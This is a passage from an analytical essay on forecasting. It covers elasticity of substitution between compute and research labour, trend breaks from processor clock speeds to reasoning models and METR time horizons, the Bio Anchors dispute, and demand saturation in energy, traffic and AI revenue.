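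American oil is a clearer case. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert assumed that the country would produce a total of either 150 or 200 billion barrels, fitted a bell-shaped curve to each total, and forecast a peak between 1965 and 1970. Production peaked in 1970, at 9.6 million barrels a day, and by 2008 it had fallen to 5 million. Then horizontal drilling and hydraulic fracturing made it profitable to extract oil from shale. Production passed the old record in 2018 and exceeded 13 million barrels a day in 2024.

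For almost four decades, people had little reason to doubt Hubbert's method based on the data. But he treated the total amount of recoverable oil as fixed, so neither higher prices nor better drilling could raise it in his forecast. He did expect nuclear power to replace oil.

### Elasticity of substitution

The AEC's forecast failed partly because nothing could easily replace skilled labour in building a reactor, while Jevons's failed because other fuels could replace coal. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 percent. If σ is 2 and wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of machines, companies use about 2 percent more machinery per worker.

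The constant-elasticity formula from the Takeoff Speeds model works for any two inputs K and L, and σ sets its exponent:

output = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Let K be the compute available for AI research and L the research labour. Both start at 1, which gives an output of 1. Then AI raises L to 100 while K stays at 1. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and output only about doubles, as in the earlier example with two tasks. If σ is 1, ρ is zero and the formula becomes the square root of K × L, which is 10. If the inputs are perfect substitutes, output is their average, 50.5.

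| Elasticity σ | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.89 | 7 | About 300 |
| 1 | 10 | No ceiling |
| 2.58 | 35 | No ceiling |
| Perfect substitutes | 50 | No ceiling |

A scarce input puts a ceiling on output only if the elasticity of substitution between it and other inputs is below 1. The ceiling can still be very high. At an elasticity of 0.89, a forecaster who ignored it would notice little error for a long time.

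The elasticity of substitution depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Inside a nuclear plant, more concrete could not replace an engineer who understood the new safety rules, but on the grid, coal power was a nearly perfect substitute for nuclear power. Both facts made nuclear forecasts less accurate, because the plants became expensive and customers had an alternative.

The elasticity also changes with time. A factory with coal-fired boilers can't burn oil next week, but its owners can buy different boilers within ten years. New inventions can raise the elasticity further, as shale drilling in effect did. An estimate from past data may therefore be too low for a long-term forecast, which is easy to overlook because the formula holds σ constant.

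### Compute and labour in AI research

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made a first estimate of σ for research at leading AI companies. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, for a total of 27 yearly observations. They assumed that each company chooses the cheapest mix of staff and compute for the research it wants to do, which implies

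ln(compute ÷ staff) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

The estimate of σ is the slope of this line, which was 2.58 in the main version. At that value, if wages double relative to the price of compute, a company uses about six times as much compute per employee. This would make labour a good substitute for compute. Researchers could, for example, plan experiments more carefully and run fewer of them.

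In a second version, research depends on the number of experiments a company can run on models close in size to its largest. A method that helps a small model may not help a large one, so useful tests need more compute as models grow. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

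The two versions disagree because they measure different prices. A FLOP became much cheaper relative to a researcher's time, and companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute, as one would expect if compute can replace researchers' time. But the largest models grew so fast that an experiment of that size became more expensive relative to a researcher's time. Companies still spent a growing share on experiments, which suggests that researchers' time could not replace them.

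If the stock of chips is fixed and the elasticity is below 1, AI labour can add only a limited amount to research. Progress could then keep accelerating only if new ideas became easier to find as algorithms improved, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. If the elasticity is above 1, the outcome depends on whether extra research effort outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, as in the research-loop equation.

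We can't determine from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption matters most for the second version, because it makes the number of large experiments constant. The headcounts also include staff who don't do research, and many of the wages are estimates from job postings and similar sources.

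The main result is also sensitive to how the price of compute is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu changed the calculation, the estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They call the results qualitatively similar, but the estimate moved from above 1 to below it. The standard error is about 0.1, so the true value in that variant could still be slightly above 1.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) call the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed. They accept that an explosion driven by software alone looks impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. But researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments, and AI might help them do so more reliably. That would let them learn more from the same chips.

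Other forecasters assume a value for the elasticity. For technological research in general, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses an elasticity of 1 and gives cognitive labour a weight of 0.7, because about 70 percent of research spending goes on labour. With these values, a hundredfold increase in labour raises research effort 25-fold. The spending share is a reasonable basis for the weight, but it doesn't show that the elasticity is 1.

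Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models a different bottleneck, the research tasks that AI can't do. The elasticity between tasks is 0.61, so they replace each other poorly. But as AI takes over some tasks, people can move to the others. If h is the share of tasks that only people can do, unlimited AI labour raises research output to at most

h^(−1/(1 − 0.61)) = h^(−2.56)

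times what the same people would achieve alone. When people still have to do half of the tasks, the ceiling is about 6. When they have to do a tenth, it is about 370. A bottleneck in tasks therefore eases as AI becomes more capable, whereas experiments still need chips however capable the AI is.

In Tadepalli's simulations, AI progress kept accelerating with fixed compute and staff in 49 percent of cases. The most important uncertainty was how quickly the compute needed to run AI systems falls. But the model includes only the compute used to run AI researchers, not the compute their experiments need. Adding experiments as an input that other inputs can't easily replace would lower the 49 percent figure.

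The acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic is some indirect evidence of how well labour can substitute for compute. Cotra inferred that the company's software progress had become two to three times as fast. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, extra labour could not double research effort unless compute for experiments also grew faster. With an elasticity of zero, extra labour alone would add nothing. So if AI labour caused most of the acceleration, Whitfill and Wu's lower estimate is probably too low for research today. But this inference depends on the weights, and it is little guide to what would happen with a hundred times as much labour.

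### Chips, memory, electricity and data

A large training run needs processors, memory and electricity, and having plenty of one doesn't make up for a lack of another. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated how large a run each input would allow by 2030. Electricity was the tightest limit, at about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, while chip production allowed about 9 × 10^29.

Bio Anchors sets no physical limits on compute, since it assumes that developers can buy as much as they can pay for. But its default projection for 2030 is only about 9 × 10^27 FLOP, which is what $5.7 billion buys at 1.6 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar. Epoch AI's tightest limit is about 20 times higher. Leaving out physical scarcity should therefore cause Bio Anchors little error before the 2030s. The omission is a greater risk for forecasts that extrapolate the much faster compute growth of recent years.

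Chips are hard to replace at short notice. Chan and colleagues note that hardware improvements usually depend on manufacturing and construction cycles that take years, whereas a company can use better software almost immediately. The stock of chips is therefore nearly fixed over a few months, with better software as the main substitute, though manufacturers can build more factories over ten years.

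Memory was already in short supply going into 2026. In October 2025 SK Hynix, a leading maker of the memory used with AI chips, said that customers had claimed all of its 2026 output. Developers can reduce the memory a model needs by storing its numbers less precisely. They can also outbid the makers of phones and PCs, so a memory shortage may raise their costs more than it limits their growth.

There are more substitutes for any one source of electricity, because a data centre can run on gas, solar power with batteries, or the grid. Developers can also build elsewhere, and may have to, because voters in many American towns have opposed data centres. It is harder to add supply quickly enough. If electricity use by AI-focused data centres kept growing by 50 percent a year, as it did in 2025, it would rise 7.6-fold in five years. Berkeley Lab's highest projection for all American data centres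 is a 3.3-fold rise from 2023 to 2028. The two figures cover different groups of data centres, but they suggest that growth at the 2025 rate would soon strain the grid.

Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of internet training data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of AI progress. Experts can write new examples, but they may struggle to demonstrate tasks that AI already does better than they do.

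Developers have found a substitute for internet data in mathematics and coding, where a model can make many attempts and learn from those that a computer confirms are correct. AI research suits this method fairly well, because agents can test a change and measure the result. In biology, feedback may have to come from slow and expensive laboratory work. How easily AI-generated data can replace internet data therefore differs between fields, and a forecast for AI that can do all cognitive work depends on the fields where replacement is hardest.

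| Model | Chips | Memory and electricity | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bio Anchors | Price fixed, supply limit absent | Absent | Absent |
| Takeoff Speeds model | Responsive to investment and research | Absent | Absent |
| GATE | Responsive to investment, with extra costs for fast expansion | Absent as separate inputs | Absent |
| AI Futures Model | Fixed path for compute | Absent | Absent |

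A user can account for scarce memory or electricity in any of these models by lowering the assumed growth of compute. A data shortage is harder to add this way because it would hold back some abilities and hardly affect others, while effective compute is a single number for all of them.

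## Breaks in trend, from processor clock speeds to reasoning models

A shortage changes only one input to a forecast, while a regime shift changes the relation between the variables, so even correct inputs give a wrong answer. In the equation y = a + G × z, a location shift in z changes the average of z, while a regime shift changes G.

For a trend, the simplest regime shift is a change in the growth rate at some date T:

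before T: log Y = log Y0 + g1 × t

after T: log Y = log Y0 + g1 × T + g2 × (t − T)

Data from before time T depend only on the growth rate before T, g1, so they fit every value of the later growth rate, g2, equally well. Suppose that a quantity doubles every seven months until T and every four months afterwards. A forecaster who extends the old trend will predict about 11-fold growth in the two years after T, but the quantity will grow 64-fold. To anticipate the change, the forecaster would need to know what drives the trend.

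### Why processor clock speeds stopped rising

A processor's clock speed is the number of ticks per second that pace its work, and one gigahertz (GHz) is a billion ticks. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained why smaller transistors could run faster without making a chip hotter. The power a transistor uses for switching is roughly

power ∝ C × V^2 × f

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it stores per volt), V the supply voltage and f the clock speed. If engineers shrink every dimension and the voltage by a factor of 1.4, C falls by 1.4, V^2 falls by 2, and f can rise by 1.4. Each transistor then uses half the power. Twice as many fit in the same area, so the heat per unit of area stays the same. This is Dennard scaling.

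Dennard scaling depends on lowering the voltage with each shrink. A transistor is a switch that turns on above a threshold voltage, and a lower supply voltage needs a lower threshold to keep the switch fast. But a switch with a low threshold doesn't turn off completely, and the current that leaks through it rises about tenfold for every tenth of a volt taken off the threshold. For decades the leakage was too small to matter. By the mid-2000s it made up a large share of a chip's power, and manufacturers could no longer cut the voltage much. At a fixed voltage, shrinking transistors 1.4-fold and raising the clock speed by the same factor doubles the heat per unit of area.

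Shortly before clock speeds broke from their trend, Intel's Patrick Gelsinger predicted in *Microprocessors for the New Millennium* (2001) that a processor in 2010 would have a billion transistors and run at 20 to 30 GHz. Clock speeds had been doubling almost every two years. Continuing at that rate from the 1.5 GHz of Intel's Pentium 4 would have given about 40 GHz by 2010, so the forecast already allowed for some slowdown.

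Gelsinger also knew about power use, the variable that made the forecast fail. The same paper projects power use under the old trends, calls the result "prohibitively large", and recommends putting several processors on one chip. Its main clock speed forecast doesn't account for this problem.

The industry's joint plan, ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2001), was more cautious but had the same problem. It projected that clock speeds would pass 11 GHz in 2010. The 1999 edition had projected 4.15 GHz for 2005, according to Design & Reuse's *Processor technology pace may slightly accelerate in 2001 technology roadmap*. The 2001 edition raised this to 5.2 GHz, about three years before the trend ended.

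| Year | Clock speed in the 2001 roadmap | Intel's fastest desktop processors |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1.7 GHz | 2.0 GHz |
| 2005 | 5.2 GHz | 3.8 GHz |
| 2010 | 11.5 GHz | Under 4 GHz |
| 2016 | 28.8 GHz | A little over 4 GHz |

The roadmap was partly a list of what the industry would have to develop to stay on trend, and it included a warning not to treat its numbers as certain. One target was to lower the supply voltage from 1.1 volts in 2001 to 0.6 volts in 2010, but desktop processors in 2010 still ran at about 1 volt. Switching power rises with the square of the voltage, so at 1 volt the roadmap's 11.5 GHz chip would have used about 600 watts, well above the roadmap's limit of 218 watts.

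The roadmap therefore included voltage but had the wrong value for it. A forecast that simply extended past clock speeds omitted both voltage and leakage.

Leakage may not be the whole explanation. PC Gamer's *Intel explains why we don't have 10GHz processors by now* quotes Intel's Victoria Zhislina, who emphasises that a processor splits each instruction into steps. Each clock tick has to last long enough for the slowest step. Designers can split the steps further, but Gelsinger had already noted that long chains of steps are hard to keep busy while the processor waits for memory. These constraints would have limited clock speeds even on a cooler chip, though they explain the sudden stall less well than leakage does.

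The trend in transistor counts held. The Pentium 4 had 42 million transistors in 2000, and a six-core Intel processor had 1.17 billion in 2010. That is one doubling every 1.9 years, almost exactly the rate Gelsinger had measured for the previous three decades. The paper's transistor forecast was therefore right, but its clock speed forecast was six to eight times too high. A smaller transistor still uses less power if the clock speed stays the same, so manufacturers kept adding transistors and used them to put more processors on each chip.

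Intel's earlier forecast, from 1989, had underestimated clock speeds. It extended twenty years of data to predict that a processor in 2000 would have 50 million transistors and run at over 250 megahertz. The transistor count was about right, but the Pentium 4 ran at six times the predicted speed. Clock speeds had flattened in the mid-1980s, then the trend broke upward in the 1990s after a change in the type of transistor.

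For AI, growth in computation per dollar mattered more than growth in clock speeds. It continued after clock speeds stopped rising because training a neural network involves many operations that can run in parallel. Graphics processors, which later trained most neural networks, passed a trillion operations per second before 2010, the year for which Gelsinger had forecast that speed.

### Training compute after 2010

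The computation used in the largest AI training runs also broke from its earlier trend. Jaime Sevilla and co-authors estimated in 2022 that it doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards. Over ten years, the earlier rate gives a 64-fold increase and the later rate gives about a millionfold increase.

Before 2010, compute grew at about the same rate as chips improved, so a forecaster could treat spending as constant with little error. Then neural networks started to work well on graphics processors, which gave developers a reason to spend more. The error from omitting spending became noticeable only once spending changed.

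Bio Anchors came out ten years after this break and has a rising path for spending. The next break came after its publication.

### Time horizons and reasoning models

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, so they use more computation for each answer. Developers train them to do this well by rewarding correct results. OpenAI released the first widely known one, o1-preview, in September 2024. Until then, a model's ability depended mostly on its training compute and algorithms. Now the same trained network could solve harder problems by using more computation per answer, which changed the relation between training compute and ability that compute-based forecasts rely on.

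METR has the best-known series for checking whether progress sped up. It times skilled people on software tasks, runs each AI on the same tasks, and fits a curve of the form

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (L ÷ h)^s)

where L is how long the task takes a person, h is the AI's 50 percent time horizon, and s sets how steeply success falls with length. METR (2026) re-estimated the trend in January with a larger set of tasks.

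| Period | Doubling time, 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks | Growth per year, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

Each period runs to late 2025, so the first row includes the fast years and understates the contrast. For that row, METR also reused its old estimates for models from before 2023. The new set of tasks makes the line from GPT-4 to GPT-5 steeper. It lowered GPT-4's estimated time horizon by 35 or 57 percent, depending on the GPT-4 version, and raised GPT-5's by 55 percent.

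A gradual change might fit the data about as well as a break. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at around 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. These figures come from the older tasks, and each is based on a handful of models.

Growth stayed fast in 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recounts that in January, when the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, she guessed it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20, and she went higher to allow for a possible speed-up. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, although the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5 to 66. It solved so many of the hardest tasks that METR had trouble finding its limit. Since May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier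 AI Models* has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), METR's update of 20 November, uses longer tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months (about 110 days). If a work week is 40 hours, that time horizon is twice what the old trend implied for the end of 2026.

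Errors in the human times probably didn't create the trend. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10 percent, although a systematic error in the human times could change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3. METR may have hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which could affect the doubling time, but this hasn't been tested.

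The time-horizon scale itself is a bigger problem. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that each doubling in the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Tasks of 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks of 2 minutes, but beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. An AI whose time horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

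The best models crossed that easy stretch in 2024 and early 2025, just when growth seemed to speed up. Growth did not slow again afterwards, as it should have if the scale were the only cause. OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of two hours in April 2025, and the rise to 12 hours ten months later implies a doubling about every four months. The 12-hour figure is shaky, but METR's November update supports the same conclusion.

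*WeirdML Time Horizons* shows a different pattern. It uses a set of unusual machine-learning problems and an AI's guesses of how long each would take a person. The time horizon rose 15-fold in the 15 months from GPT-4 to o1-preview but only six-fold in the next 17 months, which looks more like a one-off jump than a lasting increase in the growth rate. A one-off jump leaves earlier forecasts too low by a constant factor, whereas a lasting increase makes their error grow every year.

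A broader measure does show a change in speed. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined results from 38 tests of 179 models into one score for each model. They then fitted two straight lines to the best models' scores, estimating from the data where the lines met. Scores rose 0.35 points a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards, 1.95 times as fast. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are about one point apart on this scale.

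This falls just short of the group's threshold for detection, a twofold speed-up. The method also found a speed-up 38 percent of the time when Ho and colleagues ran it on artificial data that had none. April 2024 is five months before o1-preview, so if the date is right, reasoning models can't have started the acceleration. But the date may be wrong, since the method has few top models to work with. All the models that set new records after September 2024 were reasoning models.

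A second break may have followed. METR found a 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic relative to a baseline of March 2024 to October 2025, which is almost entirely after the first break. If both estimates are right and comparable, Anthropic's models are improving nearly four times as fast as the best models did before 2024.

### The dispute over Bio Anchors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, objected to Bio Anchors in 2021 because he expected a new paradigm to make its calculation irrelevant. Nobody could build a working aeroplane in 1900 and many people could by 1920, but it would be odd to describe this as a fall in the engine power that flight requires. He also argued that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones sooner.

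Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replied in February 2026 that no such shift had occurred. He counts only two kinks in AI trends, one in training compute around 2010 and one in time horizons around 2024. Bio Anchors already included the first. He considers the second too small to matter much in a forecast that spans about twelve orders of magnitude, and thinks Yudkowsky was right about earlier dates because deep learning produced results quickly. He attributes most of the error in Bio Anchors to the rate of algorithmic progress it assumed.

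Alexander's critics answer that reasoning models are exactly what Yudkowsky had in mind. They point to GPT-5, which by rough estimates took only two to three times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had taken about a hundred times as much as the one before.

One can test this with the relation that Whitfill and colleagues use, in which a 1 percent rise in effective compute raises the time horizon by 0.45 percent. They estimate that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year, which makes 20-fold over the 2.4 years between the two models. With 2.5 times the training compute, effective compute rises 50-fold, and the time horizon should rise by

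50^0.45 ≈ 6

It actually rose about 60-fold, from 3.5 minutes to 214. To explain the missing factor of ten, effective compute would have to be about 170 times larger, or 2.2 orders of magnitude. On the paths that Bio Anchors assumes from 2025, effective compute grows by about 0.37 orders of magnitude a year, so an increase of that size would take about six years. That is a significant gap, but much smaller than the twenty years by which Alexander thinks the forecast was late.

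Even six years may be too many. GPT-4's time horizon of 3.5 minutes is near the start of Fithian's easy stretch, and the rise from there to 30 minutes is a factor of almost nine, which accounts for nearly all of the excess. The 0.45 figure also comes from small families of models and may not hold for the largest ones. So the comparison between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is weaker evidence for the critics than it first appears, and the continued fast growth at longer time horizons is better evidence.

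Ho and colleagues' score also suggests that extending the old trend line in September 2024 would have only slightly underestimated the best models a year later. But at the two rates they found, the gap between the old and new trends grows from 0.34 points after one year to 1.7 after five, and the five-year gap is larger than the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Alexander's argument is therefore better supported for the past than for any forecast that still uses the old rate.

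The critics are right that training compute alone became a worse guide to ability, but this doesn't establish Yudkowsky's stronger claim that the calculation would be irrelevant. Reasoning models are still large neural networks that need huge training runs, and a forecaster can count the new technique as a one-off gain in software. Letting models think longer can't extend that gain indefinitely, because at some point computing an answer costs more than paying a person for it. Yudkowsky could still be right if a later method produces transformative AI in a way that depends little on training compute.

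### Which models could represent a break

Bio Anchors has no variable for the computation an AI uses when answering. Cotra distinguished steady algorithmic progress from breakthroughs that make an impossible task feasible, but progress in the model is smooth from year to year. A user who expected reasoning models could have lowered the compute requirement by hand.

The Takeoff Speeds model accounts for this break better than GATE does, because it lets plentiful computation for running AI partly make up for less training. In GATE, computation for running AI adds digital workers but doesn't make each one more capable. Neither model includes the discovery of a new method as an event.

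The AI Futures Model starts from measured time horizons, so its users can enter a faster trend once they see one. They can also make each doubling take less time than the last, but this produces only a gradual acceleration. Whitfill and colleagues' model is the least able to represent a break, because it ties growth in time horizons to growth in compute. In one variant, extra compute becomes less useful as total compute grows, but this allows only for a slowdown.

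| Model | Change in growth rate | Compute for answering |
|---|---|---|
| Bio Anchors | Only if the user changes a preset path | Absent |
| Takeoff Speeds model | Gradual, as AI automates research | Can partly replace training compute |
| GATE | Gradual, through automation and investment | Adds digital workers |
| AI Futures Model | Gradual, or by refitting to new data | Reflected in measured time horizons |
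| Whitfill and colleagues' model | Only in proportion to compute growth | Absent |

A forecaster could add random breaks to any of these models. Two breaks since 2010 would suggest a chance of roughly 10 percent a year, or about 65 percent for at least one break within ten years. But two events are too few to estimate a rate reliably, and they don't indicate how large the next break will be. Both breaks sped up AI progress, but the break in clock speeds was a slowdown.

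## Demand that levels off

Growth can also slow gradually because demand saturates, which happens when most people who want a product already have it and don't want much more of it. Few households need a second fridge, so fridge sales rise quickly while homes are getting their first one and then fall to the level needed for replacements.

A forecaster who extends the early growth rate leaves out this ceiling. The usual way to include it is a logistic curve, the simplest kind of S-curve:

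exponential: y(t) = y0 × e^(r × t)

logistic: y(t) = K ÷ (1 + (K ÷ y0 − 1) × e^(−r × t))

Here y0 is the starting level, r is the early growth rate, and K is the ceiling. Both curves in the table start at 1 and have an early growth rate of 0.5.

| Year | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 | Logistic, ceiling 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 7.4 | 7.3 | 6.9 |
| 6 | 20 | 20 | 17 |
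| 10 | 148 | 129 | 60 |
| 14 | 1,097 | 523 | 92 |

The growth rate of a logistic curve is r × (1 − y ÷ K), so it falls in proportion to how full the market is. In year 4, with a ceiling of 100, the market is 7 percent full and the growth rate has fallen from 0.5 to 0.465. Errors of a few percent in the sales figures would hide that drop. Six years later, the exponential forecast is about two and a half times the logistic value.

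Fitting a logistic curve to early data isn't a reliable way to find the ceiling on demand, because a curve with a ceiling of 1,000 fits those data almost as well as one with a ceiling of 100. Standard fits can also put the ceiling far too low, as the solar forecasts showed, so a forecaster needs some other way to find it.

### Electricity's share and air conditioners in California

In the 1960s Chauncey Starr projected the share of America's primary energy that would be used to generate electricity. The share had grown by 2.6 percent a year for decades, and on that trend it would reach 50 percent by 2000. The actual figure was 33 percent. At the same growth rate, the share would have reached 100 percent 27 years later. Craig and colleagues point out that it can't go higher than that, but Starr's article did not discuss where the limit might lie.

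Overestimating electricity's share of energy use by a factor of 1.5 is a modest error for a long-range forecast, but it multiplies any error in total energy use. A half share of the 201 exajoules that Dupree and West expected would have been about 100 exajoules of electricity, three times the actual amount.

The miss doesn't prove that electricity's share had saturated at 33 percent, because oil shocks and expensive nuclear plants could have slowed its growth even if it still had plenty of room to rise. Arithmetically, the growth rate had to fall at some point, but Starr's method couldn't indicate when.

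California's energy planners got a similar question right by counting. Builders and homeowners in the Sacramento valley began installing air conditioners in the 1960s, and by the late 1970s nearly every household had one. The planners could write

electricity for cooling = number of homes × share with air conditioning × use per air-conditioned home

The middle term can't go much above 100 percent. If it rises from 10 to 95 percent in fifteen years, it grows by 16 percent a year, but after that it can grow only about 5 percent more in total. The California Energy Commission used this reasoning to predict, correctly, that growth in electricity demand would slow. Utilities later cancelled many of the power plants they had ordered.

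The other two terms could have made the forecast wrong. Craig and colleagues acknowledge that people might have built larger houses or kept them cooler. But electricity use for home air conditioning hardly changed between 1975 and 1999. State and federal efficiency laws probably helped keep it steady, so saturation may not be the full explanation.

Counting works for uses that already exist. Someone who counted air conditioners, fridges and lights in 1975 would have found a limit to demand for each, but would not have counted home computers.

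### Road traffic and air travel

Car travel has a less obvious limit, because even someone who can afford any amount of petrol has only so many hours to spend driving. Craig and colleagues give this as an example of saturation. A person who drives an hour a day at an average of 50 kilometres an hour covers about 18,000 kilometres a year, and only faster roads or more time in the car can raise that.

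In 1989 the British government forecast that road traffic would grow by 83 to 142 percent between 1988 and 2025. The low forecast is equivalent to steady growth of 1.6 percent a year. Traffic was almost exactly on that path in 2007, about 35 percent above its 1988 level. It then fell for several years and recovered during the 2010s, but in 2019 it was only about 45 to 50 percent above its 1988 level, compared with 66 percent on the low path.

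American traffic followed a similar course, falling from 3.03 trillion vehicle miles in 2007 to 2.95 trillion in 2011, then rising to 3.26 trillion in 2019. Some analysts took the fall as a sign that rich countries had reached "peak car". Others blamed the recession and expensive petrol, and expected driving to recover with incomes.

American driving per person seems to have roughly levelled off, while income and petrol prices moved it up and down around that level. The recovery seems to favour the second group, since it came as petrol got cheaper and more people had jobs. But between 2007 and 2019 the population grew by about 9 percent and traffic by about 8 percent, so driving per person was no higher after a long economic expansion than before the recession. It had also stopped rising around 2005, before the recession began. The case isn't settled, because high petrol prices before the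 recession could explain the early part of the plateau.

Airlines mistook a temporary surge in demand for a lasting trend, the opposite of the mistake made by people who declared peak car. In 1978 the American government stopped controlling air fares and routes. Weil's *Why Markets Make Mistakes* describes how new airlines with lower costs entered the market, fares fell, and demand grew much faster than before for five to eight years. Airlines expected this growth to continue and ordered aircraft to match. Growth later settled between its earlier rate and its rate during the surge.

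The orders made the error worse in two ways. Airlines with too many seats cut fares to fill them, and the extra passengers looked like a reason to order more aircraft. A rush of orders, as in 1988 to 1990, also lengthened the wait for delivery, so airlines had to forecast further ahead. Suppose an airline expects demand to grow 10 percent a year but it grows only 5 percent. If aircraft take two years to arrive, the airline ends up with 10 percent too much capacity. If they take five years, the excess is 26 percent.

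Weil adds that demand for air travel becomes more sensitive to fares as a market matures. Business travel, the base demand, levels off, while tourists keep responding to cheaper tickets. Demand also comes to depend less on economic growth, so a forecaster who estimates both effects from early data will underestimate the effect of fares and overestimate the effect of growth.

### Spending ceilings in the AI models

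At least three things could level off in AI, possibly at different times: what developers spend on training, what customers pay, and how much a more capable system is worth to those customers. For example, a company can keep raising its training budget for years after its sales stall if investors are willing to fund it.

In Bio Anchors, Cotra caps spending on the largest training run at 1 percent of the leading economy's GDP. If that GDP is about $30 trillion in 2025 and grows by 3 percent a year, spending reaches the cap around 2043, at roughly $500 billion. Growth in spending then drops from 41 to 3 percent a year. If nothing further limits the other inputs, growth in effective compute falls from about 0.37 to 0.23 orders of magnitude a year.

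One percent of GDP is high but has near precedents. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan project get?* puts the Manhattan Project's peak cost at 0.4 percent of American GDP and the Apollo programme's at 0.8 percent. But those figures are for whole government programmes, while Cotra's ceiling applies to a single training run.

The ceiling can't affect any date before the 2040s. It doesn't depend on what AI earns, and the budget would follow the same path even if customers bought nothing.

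For GATE's imaginary planner, each addition to consumption counts for less as people get richer. The value of consuming an amount c is

value = (c^(1 − η) − 1) ÷ (1 − η)

where η sets how quickly the benefit of extra consumption fades. If η is 2, doubling consumption from 1 to 2 adds 0.5, doubling it again adds 0.25, and a third doubling adds 0.125. A planner with a high η has less reason to give up consumption now to make a rich future richer, so it invests less in AI.

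GATE therefore includes a form of saturation for the economy as a whole, but not for particular products. The model treats everything the economy makes as one good, so it can't represent people buying all the cheap software they want and spending the savings on restaurant meals. Epoch AI calls the demand side of the model relatively simple and notes that it leaves out income effects, the changes in what people buy as they get richer. The model also uses a fixed list of tasks, which excludes new kinds of work that cheap AI might create.

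For the revenue anchor in the AI Futures Model, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, relate the leading developer's revenue to its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index:

revenue = current revenue × 10^(gain in score ÷ 15)

So far revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the best score, which currently rises by about 15 points a year. The formula gives the score at which revenue reaches the level the forecaster chose for automated coding.

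This curve is exponential, so it has no ceiling. The AI Futures Project expects growth to slow soon and therefore sets the current rate, by judgement, at five- to sevenfold a year instead of tenfold. That may be adequate for a short forecast. At sixfold annual growth, the $65 billion a year that Anthropic was reportedly earning in July would become $390 billion after one year and $2.3 trillion after two. In August, the three forecasters' median dates for automated coding ranged from November 2027 to January 2030, so a ceiling could matter a lot for the later dates. None of the methods in their November update extrapolates revenue.

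Revenue in this model also doesn't fund compute, because the forecasters set the growth of compute separately. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo wrote in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that they expected growth in training compute to slow. In August the model still used compute projections from the previous December, although Halstead had since come to expect more capital spending.

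### AI revenue and capital spending in 2026

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) finds no sign that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic is levelling off. Its revenue figures are run rates, which scale a recent period's revenue up to a full year.

| Date | Combined run rate | Yearly growth since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | $2.1 billion | |
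| Start of 2025 | $6.5 billion | 3.1-fold |
| Start of 2026 | $30 billion | 4.7-fold |
| August 2026 | $105 billion | 7.5-fold |

Part of the rise comes from accounting. When customers buy through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the full price and OpenAI counts only its own share, so the total rises if a customer switches from OpenAI to Anthropic. Revenue nearly doubled in the first three months of 2026 and then took about four months to double again, so growth may also have slowed within the year.

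OpenAI's revenue then stalled. Mills (2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*) put its annualized revenue at $50 billion in October. Forlini (2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*) reported that it was still about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly 20 percent below the company's target.

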